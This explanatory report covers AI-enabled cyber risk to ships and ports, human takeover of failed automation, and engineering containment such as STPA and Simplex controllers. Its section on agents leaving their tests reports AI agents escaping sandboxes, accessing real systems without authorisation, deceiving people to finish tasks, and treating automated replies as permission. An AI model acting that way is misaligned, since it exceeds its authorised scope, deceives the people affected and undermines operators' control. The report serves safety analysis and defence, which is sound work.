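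The test is weaker evidence that AI could override safety functions. Firewalls and network barriers delayed the models, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting remotely. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the model that moved the robotic arm first mapped the arm's protection zones and limits, then made a controlled movement. This does not show that the model could have forced the arm past those limits. People also had to approve each exploit and each physical action. Booz Allen calls its findings preliminary and has not named the two models, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the test.

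Frenos, another security company, tested only planning. It gave ten models information about industrial systems such as waterworks and asked for plans of attack. The best three produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But they fully succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*. Neither report defines the two measures. Frenos found that some plans were missing steps and others assumed access the attacker did not have, which probably explains the gap.

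In a real intrusion, attackers used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water utility's management interface as a possible route to the utility's control systems. This reduced the time and expertise the attackers needed to find a target, but the security company Dragos found no evidence that they got from the office network into the control systems.

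### How hard is it to disable a ship?

Quinton DuBose, a former Coast Guard cyber official, doubts that hackers can simply take over a supertanker. "Ships are incredibly complicated systems," he told CBS News. A program that works on one ship may fail on another with a different engine and controllers, and the crew can take over the engine and steering by hand. An attacker who wants to cause an accident also has to strike during the short part of the voyage when the ship is near land, a bridge or other traffic.

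Intruders reached the networks of two tankers near Gibraltar in August 2026, but nobody has established that they interfered with the engines. Attackers disrupted American water utilities the same year, causing physical effects that included flooding. Others shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

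These attacks also suggest that physical disruption does not require rare skill, because people managed it without any known help from AI. Rear Admiral Grable of the Coast Guard said an attacker would have to be "not necessarily that sophisticated" to get from a tanker's computers to its machinery. Rob Lee of Dragos said that on many ships a single firewall separates the satellite internet connection from a network shared by navigation, propulsion and steering, and he thinks AI is good at finding such weak points. An attacker does not need full control of a ship either, since one loose wire was enough to black out the Dali. DuBose himself thinks the realistic threat is that someone disrupts one important system enough to make the ship unsafe.

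Low costs also let an attacker try many targets. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If each attempt had the 1.5 per cent chance of success from the invented example, an attacker who tried 100 ships would have a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which real ones would not be, because the first few might alert the other owners. Even so, it is much easier to cause an accident somewhere than to disable a particular ship at a particular moment.

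Companies that can watch for misuse still control the most capable models, but this protection may not last. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot switch it off. In mid-2026, AISI (2026) found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI expects open-weight models could match the recent results in 2027. Open-weight models did much worse in the Frenos test, where the best scored 36.2 per cent, so the lag may be longer for industrial targets.

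AI has probably greatly reduced the expertise needed to break into a weakly defended office network, and reduced the expertise needed to reach industrial controllers by a smaller amount. No one has shown that AI can overcome a separate safety function. An AI-assisted attack is therefore more likely to stop a terminal for days than to wreck a ship. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it highly likely that AI will increase the threat to critical infrastructure, particularly to poorly secured operational technology (OT). It also expects a divide between organisations that can use AI to defend themselves and a large number that cannot keep up.

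### What 120 million blocked attempts mean

American ports reported a rise in attempted intrusions in November 2026. Arora's *US ports facing growing wave of cyberattack attempts targeting vital infrastructure* quotes Kent Britton, chief executive of the port of Corpus Christi, as saying that attacks had surged to "hundreds if not thousands" a day. The Port of Los Angeles said it had blocked 120 million attempts in August, nearly twice its monthly average for 2023.

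These counts do not measure danger. The Los Angeles figure is about 45 attempts a second, so nearly all of them must come from automatic programs that guess passwords or probe for open connections at thousands of organisations. It is also more than a thousand times the daily figure for Corpus Christi, a gap much more likely to come from what each port counts as an attempt than from a thousandfold difference in risk. A port can double its count by installing a more sensitive detector. The count may also miss a successful intrusion, because nobody blocked it.

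The figures also do not show how much of the rise is due to AI. The FBI warned in November that hackers were using an AI tool called Artex to automate attacks, but Britton mainly spoke of AI making matters worse in future. The Coast Guard's count of maritime cyber incidents, which rose by 17 per cent in 2025, is probably a better guide, though it depends on what companies report.

More useful measures would be how many intruders got in, how far they went and how many hours of work the port lost. By those measures, there are few known cases at American ports in 2026. North Carolina's ports had delays and worked manually for a time. Maersk lost data to intruders in November but said its operations continued normally. Defences are also growing from a low base. Corpus Christi, which exports about 2.3 million barrels of crude oil a day, had no full-time cyber security staff four years ago and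 is about to hire its fourth, according to Exame.

### AI agents that left their tests

In 2026 several AI agents entered or tried to influence real systems that their operators had not meant them to touch. Most were taking part in security tests.

In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal tests. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had entered the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

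Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations. A configuration error had connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that one model recognised that its target was real and continued, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. The rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs does not measure how the models behave when they can reach real systems, since in most runs they presumably could not.

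AISI had its own incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, and one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

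AISI had given these agents internet access and disabled some of their safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, and AISI concludes that they did so to finish the task. AISI remains unsure whether the agents understood that these people were real.

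AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation where it could not reach live systems. The model completed an unauthorised attack through other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to specify exactly which systems were in scope. It often requested permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that reply as approval. An agent working at a port could make the same mistake if software answered its requests for approval.

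In all these cases, agents acted on IT systems without authorisation. This matters for shipping because ports depend on IT and outside software, and because written instructions did not reliably keep the agents within their limits. But the agents were working on hacking tasks, often with safeguards turned off. An agent that plans berths has a different task and usually fewer tools, and nobody has reported one breaking into a system.

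### Could dependence make an AI harder to stop?

Some people who study AI risk worry about a wider loss of control, in which people cannot easily stop a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its operators do not share. Dependence on automation could contribute to this. If AI systems run ports, power grids and waterworks, and people can no longer do the work by hand, switching the AI off would cause serious harm, so operators might hesitate or keep running a system they no longer trust.

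A simple rule for an operator shows how this works. Stopping the system is worthwhile if

p > C / L

where p is the probability that the system is acting harmfully, C is the cost of stopping it and L is the harm that stopping it would prevent. Suppose L is $1 billion. If staff can take over by hand and a stoppage costs $10 million, the operator should stop at a suspicion of 1 per cent. If nobody can take over and a stoppage costs $200 million, the operator should wait until the suspicion reaches 20 per cent. An AI could do a lot of harm before the evidence became that strong. The numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them.

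The argument needs several premises, and some have better evidence than others. Some sites already cannot work by hand. At Rotterdam in 2017, the fully automated terminal stood idle while the older one nearby reopened. The premise that AI runs essential services is only partly true, since most automation at ports still follows fixed rules and most AI there gives advice. One AI model could plausibly go wrong at many sites at once, as a faulty update did in 2024, though no AI system has done so in infrastructure.

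The weakest premise is that an AI would persist in aims of its own while people tried to stop it. The agents in AISI's incident broke rules to finish tasks that people had set. None tried to escape AISI's isolated environment or attack its other systems, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI's agents did escape from their test, which is more worrying, but escaping is not the same as resisting shutdown. Chin observes that accounts of extreme AI risk tend to be vague and rarely explain step by step how today's systems would come to threaten humanity. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause several million deaths or severely disrupt the global order, and no port stoppage has come close to doing either.

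Operators have also shown that they will accept major disruption to stop an intruder. DP World Australia closed four ports for about three days because it had found one in its network. AI systems themselves need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an AI that crippled the grid or the ports might disable itself.

Even people who reject the premise about an AI's aims have reason to care how much harm it does to shut down automated systems, because this matters just as much when the problem is a faulty controller or a human intruder. A shutdown usually does less harm at a port than on a power grid, where switching off the controllers could cause the blackout that operators were trying to prevent.

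## Can people take over when automation fails?

Shutting down a system that operators no longer trust causes much less disruption if people can do its work. The operators of many ships and some terminals rely on someone to notice when a controller fails and take over. But people who only watch a machine get out of practice at its task and gradually stop watching closely.

### Bainbridge's argument

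Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can make the operator's job harder. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators the ones they could not work out how to automate. Operators then have to deal with unusual faults without the practice they used to get from routine work.

An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored the process for years may perform like a beginner. But people normally take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. An expert out of practice may also be unable to tell whether a bad result comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

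Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. In plants run by hand, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once has no time to do this.

People struggle to watch for rare faults. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a nearly unchanging display effectively for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. In Ohio in 2003, an alarm failed and nobody noticed. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without thinking about them.

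An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot may apply more and more rudder against a growing sideways push, so the heading looks normal until the rudder can turn no further.

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, supported by studies of plant operators and pilots. It suggests that ships' officers may not notice when automation fails and may handle the ship badly once they take over. The best-known accident of this kind is strong evidence of the first problem but provides little evidence of the second.

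### Thirty-three hours on the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket. Its officers thought the ship was about 17 miles away, in the traffic lanes to Boston. The weather was clear, and the engines, steering and radar all worked. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

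NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the ship's navigation error to a cable that came loose from the GPS antenna about 52 minutes after departure. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its earlier position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind or current, and the ship drifted off its track at an average of about half a knot.

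The receiver signalled the change with a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software did not check for that mark. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. After the cable came loose, both positions came from dead reckoning with the same compass and speed log, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound. Officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but this was no better as a check because they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver.

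The crew had other evidence that the ship was off course:

| When | Evidence | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the voyage | A second receiver, Loran-C, used radio stations ashore | Did not use it systematically to check the GPS |
| About 18:45 | A radar echo where they expected the first buoy of the traffic lanes | Took it for that buoy without seeing it; it probably marked a wreck |
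| About 20:30 | A yellow light, then high red lights on Nantucket | Acknowledged the lookouts' reports but did nothing |
| By 21:45 | The second buoy did not appear | The second officer told the master he had seen it |
| Up to 40 minutes before grounding | Water much shallower than expected | Had left the depth alarm set to zero instead of the usual 3 metres |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report but did nothing |

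At about 22:20 the ship swerved unexpectedly, and the second officer switched to manual steering. The master ran to the bridge, turned on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The NTSB says the crew had missed the error for more than 34 hours, though the times it lists add up to about 33 and a half.

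The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, inadequate training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. The system had worked reliably for three and a half years, and the NTSB said the officers were "sailing the map display". The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the equipment.

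The accident supports Bainbridge's point about monitoring. It does not show that the officers had lost their steering skills, because they could steer by hand but saw no reason to. Overreliance also does not fully explain why the second officer lied about the buoy. Other crews do catch such errors, as the pilot did near Bond Reef when he saw a red light ashore.

### How long a takeover takes

A takeover succeeds only if

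t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time from the start of the failure to the accident, and t(act) includes the time the ship takes to respond. A ship at 12 knots that is two nautical miles from a shoal will reach it in 10 minutes. If it must begin its turn 3 minutes before the shoal, the crew has 7 minutes to notice the problem and understand it. On the Royal Majesty, the time to notice used up nearly all of the 33 hours.

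Car drivers need an average of 2.72 seconds to take over from automation, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), although the averages in individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers are already in their seats, and a car responds almost at once. On highly automated inland vessels, the first experiments suggest that taking over requires more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations, according to *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025).

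Taking over takes longer if the person has to come from another part of the ship. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 ships' masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A resting crew member would be in a similar position if software ran the bridge and called them when it couldn't cope alone. The masters estimated that in an emergency they took 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. In their most stressful cases, they had about 8 minutes before it was too late.

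With 7 minutes available, the average master would leave about 4 minutes for a person or an alarm to notice the problem. But some masters gave times of up to 10 minutes for emergencies, which would be too late however quickly the alarm sounded. A safe design has to allow for these slower responses.

The masters gave these times from memory, and those whose ships had accidents may have been less willing to answer. In the survey's most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. A master would have only the alarms on a ship without a junior officer on the bridge.

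The time available should determine whether a person or an automatic system responds to a failure. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and manual action where operators have several minutes to work out what is happening. For failures that do harm within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

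### One operator, several ships

Staff in a remote operations centre don't have to run to the bridge, but they can't feel the ship move or look out of its windows. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator test of 32 people, some of them navigators and some video gamers. Each participant supervised one or three vessels and dealt with two critical events. The automation detected the first problem and handed over control, but the participant had to detect the second. Participants had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

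Participants did worse when they had three vessels, only 20 seconds, or no software to help them decide what to do. Navigators did no better than gamers overall, perhaps because the tasks needed little seamanship or because the groups were too small to show a difference. Participants who had watched for 30 minutes before the event were more bored than those who had watched for 5, but their performance differed only slightly. This is mildly reassuring, although Bainbridge expected attention to fail at about half an hour, and a real watch lasts much longer.

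For the 2019 master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm divided 13 people with maritime experience into groups that supervised one, three or six simulated ships. Those supervising three or six felt less aware of what was happening and reported a higher workload than those supervising one. The experiment cannot establish a safe number of ships because it had only four or five people per group and tested one prototype control desk.

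Planners have nevertheless proposed six ships per operator. That number comes from MUNIN, a European research project, and Arholm points out that the project did not explain how it had tested the figure. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a version in which an operator spends about 10 minutes an hour on each ship, in open sea with little traffic. Each ship then goes 50 minutes between inspections and, at 12 knots, covers 10 nautical miles in that time. According to the review, operators struggle to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively with current displays.

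Two ships may also need help at once. Suppose each of the six ships needs help once every five days on average, and each problem takes half an hour to solve. While the operator is busy with one ship, the chance that one of the other five calls is

5 × 0.5 / 120 ≈ 2 per cent

because five days are 120 hours. The six ships would call about 438 times a year, so a second call would arrive during a first about nine times. A colleague could take those calls, unless a common-cause failure had affected all the ships.

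Silent failures are even harder to handle. Arholm describes a 2018 experiment by Pazouki and others in which 12 people used an automated ship system that failed without an alarm. Only one of the participants without specific training noticed the failure. The experiment was small, but it suggests that training could help people notice failures as well as respond to them.

Training doesn't help a remote operator who has lost the connection to the ship. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways and concluded that it was not yet feasible without significant safeguards. A competent operator would have to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel could hold a safe position or track by itself. Researchers have often neglected this connection. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager et al., 2025) cites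 a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two studies explicitly covered communication with a remote operations centre.

### Radios, binoculars and paper

Ports have more time for people to take over, but they need more people to do it. The harbour master's plan to use radios, binoculars and paper at Corpus Christi has a good chance of working, partly because pilots and tug crews already talk by radio and watch other ships every day. There are also few enough ships to track on paper. The port's daily crude exports would fill little more than one tanker the size of the Front Eagle, though many of its tankers are smaller and other ships call there too.

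Staffing may be the harder part. A week has 168 hours, so a post staffed day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. If the harbour master needed two extra lookouts, a radio operator and a record keeper, the port would need about 20 trained people to keep those four posts filled indefinitely. Eight people could cover them for a few days on 12-hour shifts, but they would get tired while the port depended on their attention.

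A large container terminal has a much harder task, because its clerks would have to keep the yard record on paper, which they can't practise in their ordinary work. Some ports may prefer to rely entirely on prevention. "Getting taken offline is not an option," a spokesman for the Port of Virginia said, according to Arora. He was describing what was at stake, but a port can't be sure of preventing every outage.

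CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend clear written procedures and training in how to check an AI system's output by other means, such as voltage readings or the operator's own senses. Their guidance does not measure how fast skills fade or how well drills preserve them. Bainbridge argued that written procedures cannot cover every fault, so operators also need to understand the system well enough to fill the gaps.

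She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast reactions, and none can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

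How often a terminal should hold drills depends on how quickly its clerks forget. Suppose the speed at which they work with paper records falls by half for every year without practice, and each drill restores it fully. With yearly drills, they could be working at anything from full speed to half speed when a system fails. With a drill every three months, they would never fall below 84 per cent of full speed. The rate of decline here is invented, but a terminal could measure its own rate by timing each drill.

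Most drills also begin with an announcement that the system is down, so they don't test whether people notice the failure themselves, which the crew of the Royal Majesty failed to do. A better test would feed a false position or a wrong container record into a simulator without warning and measure how long people took to notice.

### The errors that automation prevents

Human failure also causes accidents, and automation can prevent some of them. In April 2025 the fishing vessel Eileen Rita ran onto an island near Boston because its captain had fallen asleep, according to Baird Maritime's *Captain’s exhaustion ends in fishing vessel grounding*. He had slept for eight hours in the previous 48, in three short periods. A simple alarm that sounded until somebody pressed a button might have woken him. On the Royal Majesty, a correctly set depth alarm could have warned the officers in time. In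 both cases, the remedy is more automation that does not depend on whatever has already failed.

Wróbel and others claimed in 2017 that autonomous ships would have had fewer accidents than crewed ships did, Arholm reports. Accident records bias this comparison because they include the errors people made but mostly leave out the accidents people prevented. They also cannot include the new accidents that autonomous ships might cause.

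The number of accidents depends on how many dangerous situations arise and how often people recover from them. Suppose a fleet without automation gets into 100 dangerous situations a year and its crews recover from 95 per cent of them, leaving five accidents. Automation reduces the situations to 20, but they are more difficult and the crews are out of practice. If the crews now recover from only 75 per cent, there are still five accidents. Any higher recovery rate would make the automated fleet safer. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have measured both rates for the same kind of ship.

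Experiments with pilots suggest that whether automation helps depends on the task. In studies that Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots using an autopilot planned less thoroughly in abnormal flying conditions, presumably because the autopilot was already dealing with them. They planned more thoroughly with it during an aircraft emergency, probably because they did not also have to fly.

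## How do engineers contain a failed controller?

If people can't take over in time, engineers have to build the system so that a failed controller does little harm. They use separate shutdown systems, limits on commands, barriers between networks and simple backup controllers. Most of these measures predate modern AI, and people have long disagreed about whether they can be enough.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

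The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Such a system is complex, meaning its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee. It is also tightly coupled, meaning one event follows another with little slack or time to intervene. Sooner or later, several small faults combine into a large accident. A power grid fits this description well. A container port is complex but has more slack, because cargo can wait.

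Perrow also distrusted added safety devices, because each one makes the system more complex. Flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft provide some evidence for this. The aircraft had two versions of its control software, so that one could cover for errors in the other, but all the software problems that appeared in the tests came from the code that managed the two versions.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Perrow by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited constant training, staff who check each other's work, and letting whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do. But a good record is consistent with Perrow's claim, which was only that an accident would happen eventually. The practices also need many well-trained people, while ports and shipowners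 often automate to employ fewer.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure to control how the parts of a system behave together, which can happen even if every part works. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferries and the devices all worked as designed, but the ferries' movement caused the devices to disable the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

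Traditional safety analysis estimates how often each part will fail and combines the results. It would probably have missed the ferry problem, because no part failed. An AI controller can cause similar trouble when it runs without a fault but gives the wrong order for the circumstances.

### One order to slow down

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The invented example below applies STPA to an AI controller that sets the speed of an autonomous cargo ship sailing up a narrow dredged channel. It covers only the order to slow down.

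The analyst begins with the losses that the owner, the port and the public want to avoid. Here they are death or injury, damage to a ship or bridge, and closure of the channel. The next step is to list hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. This ship has two main ones:

- It is too close to the bank, a bridge or another vessel.
- It is moving too slowly for the rudder to hold it in the channel.

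Engine failure does not belong on the list, because it is a possible cause of a hazard.

The analyst then draws the control loop. The AI controller sends a propeller speed command to the engine control system, which carries it out, and the ship gradually slows. A speed log, a satellite receiver and radar measure the result. The controller uses these measurements to maintain what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, its current estimate of the ship's speed, position and surroundings. A remote operator supervises the controller and can override it.

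*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that whether an order is safe depends on the context. The analyst therefore looks for circumstances in which the order could cause a hazard in each of four ways.

| How the order is unsafe | Example | Constraint on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A ship ahead stops, and the controller keeps its speed | Slow down whenever the clear water ahead is less than the ship needs to stop |
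| Given wrongly | The controller slows in a strong crosswind, and the rudder loses its effect | Keep enough speed to steer unless tugs are holding the ship |
| Mistimed | The controller slows after the last point at which the ship could have stopped | Give the order before that point, allowing for the engine's delay |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | The controller speeds up before the ship ahead has moved away, or slows until it cannot steer | Hold the order until the way is clear, but end it while the rudder still works |

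The constraints can conflict. If a ship ahead stops while a strong wind is blowing across the channel, the controller must slow the ship to avoid a collision but maintain its speed to avoid the bank. No software can satisfy both constraints. If the designers find this conflict before the ship enters the channel, they could require an escort tug, set a wind limit for entry, or ask the port to allow one ship through at a time.

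Finally, the analyst asks what could cause each unsafe order. A spoofed position could make the process model wrong, or the camera software could miss an unlit barge. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander because of a wrong process model. False signals from the lander's legs indicated that it had landed, so the software shut down its engines 40 metres above the ground. A correct order can also have no effect, for example because the engine has shut itself down, as the Dali's did at Baltimore.

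Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They developed the method, so they have an interest in this claim. They also say that the four types of unsafe action are provably complete, but the analysis can still be incomplete because the analyst has to think of the crosswind. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so it gives little help in deciding which to fix first.

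The work also grows quickly with the number of commands. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, found several unsafe actions for each control action. STPA considers four ways a command can be unsafe, so engineers analyzing a ship with 50 commands would have 200 combinations to examine, many of them in more than one context.

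Shipping has nevertheless taken up the method. *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (2022) uses it to examine a ballast pump, which can unbalance and damage a ship by leaving the wrong amount of water in a tank. Chaal (2020) notes that several researchers recommend it for the early design of autonomous ships. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* lists it among the methods designers can use to assess risk.

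### Separate protection and limits on commands

The constraints define what must not happen, and designers have to find ways to enforce them. One way is to add a safety function. For the ship in the channel, this could be a small separate computer that measures the distance ahead with its own radar and reverses the engine if that distance becomes too short.

The safety function helps only to the extent that it is independent of the controller. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI controller gives a dangerous order on 1 transit in 1,000, and the safety function misses 1 dangerous order in 100. If the two fail independently, a dangerous order gets through on 1 transit in 100,000. But if one dangerous order in ten comes from a false position that misleads both, the rate rises to about 1 in 9,000. This is why a second computer that uses the same satellite receiver adds much less protection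 than it seems to.

Power supplies can link systems in the same way. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose ventilation system was supposed to remove smoke if a battery malfunctioned. In 2013, a battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the ventilation valves, so the system could not remove the smoke.

A second copy of an AI controller gives particularly weak protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to faults that learned components share. Two image-recognition models trained on similar pictures may miss the same unlit barge. Radar would be a better check on a camera than a second camera, because it detects the barge differently.

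A safety function can also cause harm by acting when it shouldn't, as the Dali's automatic engine shutdown did. Designers therefore need to ask the same four questions about the safety function as about the main controller.

Another way to enforce a constraint is to limit the commands that the machinery will accept. If the AI controller asks for propeller speed n, a simple program can pass on

n(permitted) = min(max(n, n(min)), n(max))

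The engine treats any speed order below the minimum as the minimum, and any order above the maximum as the maximum. If the limits in the channel were 40 and 80 revolutions a minute, the engine would treat an order for 20 as an order for 40, so the ship could still steer.

Limits on a controller's orders are cheap and easy to test, but they can't detect a harmful order within the permitted range. An order for 70 revolutions a minute is within the limits, but it would be disastrous if the ship ahead had stopped. Limits can also block an action the crew needs. Many aircraft have software that prevents pilots from using reverse thrust, which slows the aircraft, until sensors show it is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas describe a landing on a runway so wet that the wheels slid over the water. The sensors did not register the landing, so the pilots could not use reverse thrust, and the aircraft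 ran off the end of the runway into a small hill. A ship's minimum speed would need an exception for emergencies, and somebody would have to decide who may use it.

### Networks that only send data out

Safety functions and limits act on the machinery. Designers can also restrict who or what can reach it by dividing the network into zones and allowing only specific messages to pass between them. For example, a terminal operating system may need to send a crane a list of containers, but it does not need to change the crane's software, so a barrier between them can block any attempt to do so.

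The trend towards integration on ships makes a failed controller harder to contain. *SAFE-MASS Sociotechnical Array Framework for Evolving Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* describes the integrated bridge as a single point of failure, through which an attacker could manipulate several functions at once. Separating these functions again would give the officer more screens to watch.

A stricter arrangement lets data leave the OT network but allows nothing back in. Some operators enforce this with a data diode, a device with only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no software error can reverse the flow. An AI system outside the network could use crane temperatures to predict which motor will fail next, but neither the AI nor an intruder who had taken it over could send a command to a crane through that link.

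The drawback is that someone has to act on the results. If a berth-planning agent worked this way, a planner would have to enter its plan by hand, and the port would lose much of the speed it bought the agent for. The arrangement also doesn't protect against bad advice, since a planner can type in a dangerous plan. Technicians still need to update the machinery, and a laptop or memory stick can carry malicious software past the barrier.

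Allowing data to flow only outward can't protect a ship that people steer from shore, because the ship has to receive steering commands. Its designers have to rely on encryption, checks on who sends each command, and limits on which commands the ship will accept.

### A simple controller in reserve

An AI controller may steer or plan better than conventional software but be too complicated to verify. The Simplex architecture lets a designer use it anyway, by pairing it with a simple controller that engineers have verified and a monitor that switches control between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois.

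Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, uses a sorting example to explain how engineers can contain a failed controller. A fast but unverified program sorts a list. A verified program prevents it from altering the items and checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but reliable program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

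A ship is harder to monitor because nobody can immediately check whether a steering order is the best one. The monitor can more easily check whether the simple controller could still keep the ship safe after the order takes effect. If it could, the monitor allows the order. If it might not, the simple controller takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses "recoverable" for states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Engineers commonly switch to the simple controller before the system reaches the edge of this set, leaving a margin for how far the system can move between checks.

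Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. It had a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that used methods from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the older methods could handle.

For the ship in the channel, suppose the simple controller does nothing but stop the ship. The monitor has to switch while

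d(clear) ≥ d(stop) + v·t(switch)

Here d(clear) is the clear water ahead, d(stop) is the distance the ship needs to stop, v is its speed, and t(switch) is the time from the decision to switch until the engine begins to brake the ship. Suppose the ship is travelling at 10 knots (5.14 metres a second), needs 2,000 metres to stop and takes 30 seconds to switch. It covers 154 metres during the switch, so the simple controller must act while there are still at least 2,154 metres of clear water ahead. The real stopping distance varies with the ship, its load and its engine.

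If the position could be wrong by 100 metres, the monitor has to allow an extra 100 metres. Speed matters more because, with a constant braking force, the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. At 5 knots, the ship would therefore need about 500 metres to stop and 577 metres in all.

Traffic can make the rule impossible to follow. Suppose another ship is approaching at a steady 10 knots in a channel too narrow for the two to pass. Under constant braking, the first ship takes about 13 minutes to stop after the switch. The other ship covers about 4,150 metres in the total time, so the monitor would have to act while the ships were still 6.3 kilometres apart. In a busy channel with bends, the simple controller would control the ship most of the time, and the owner would get little use from the AI.

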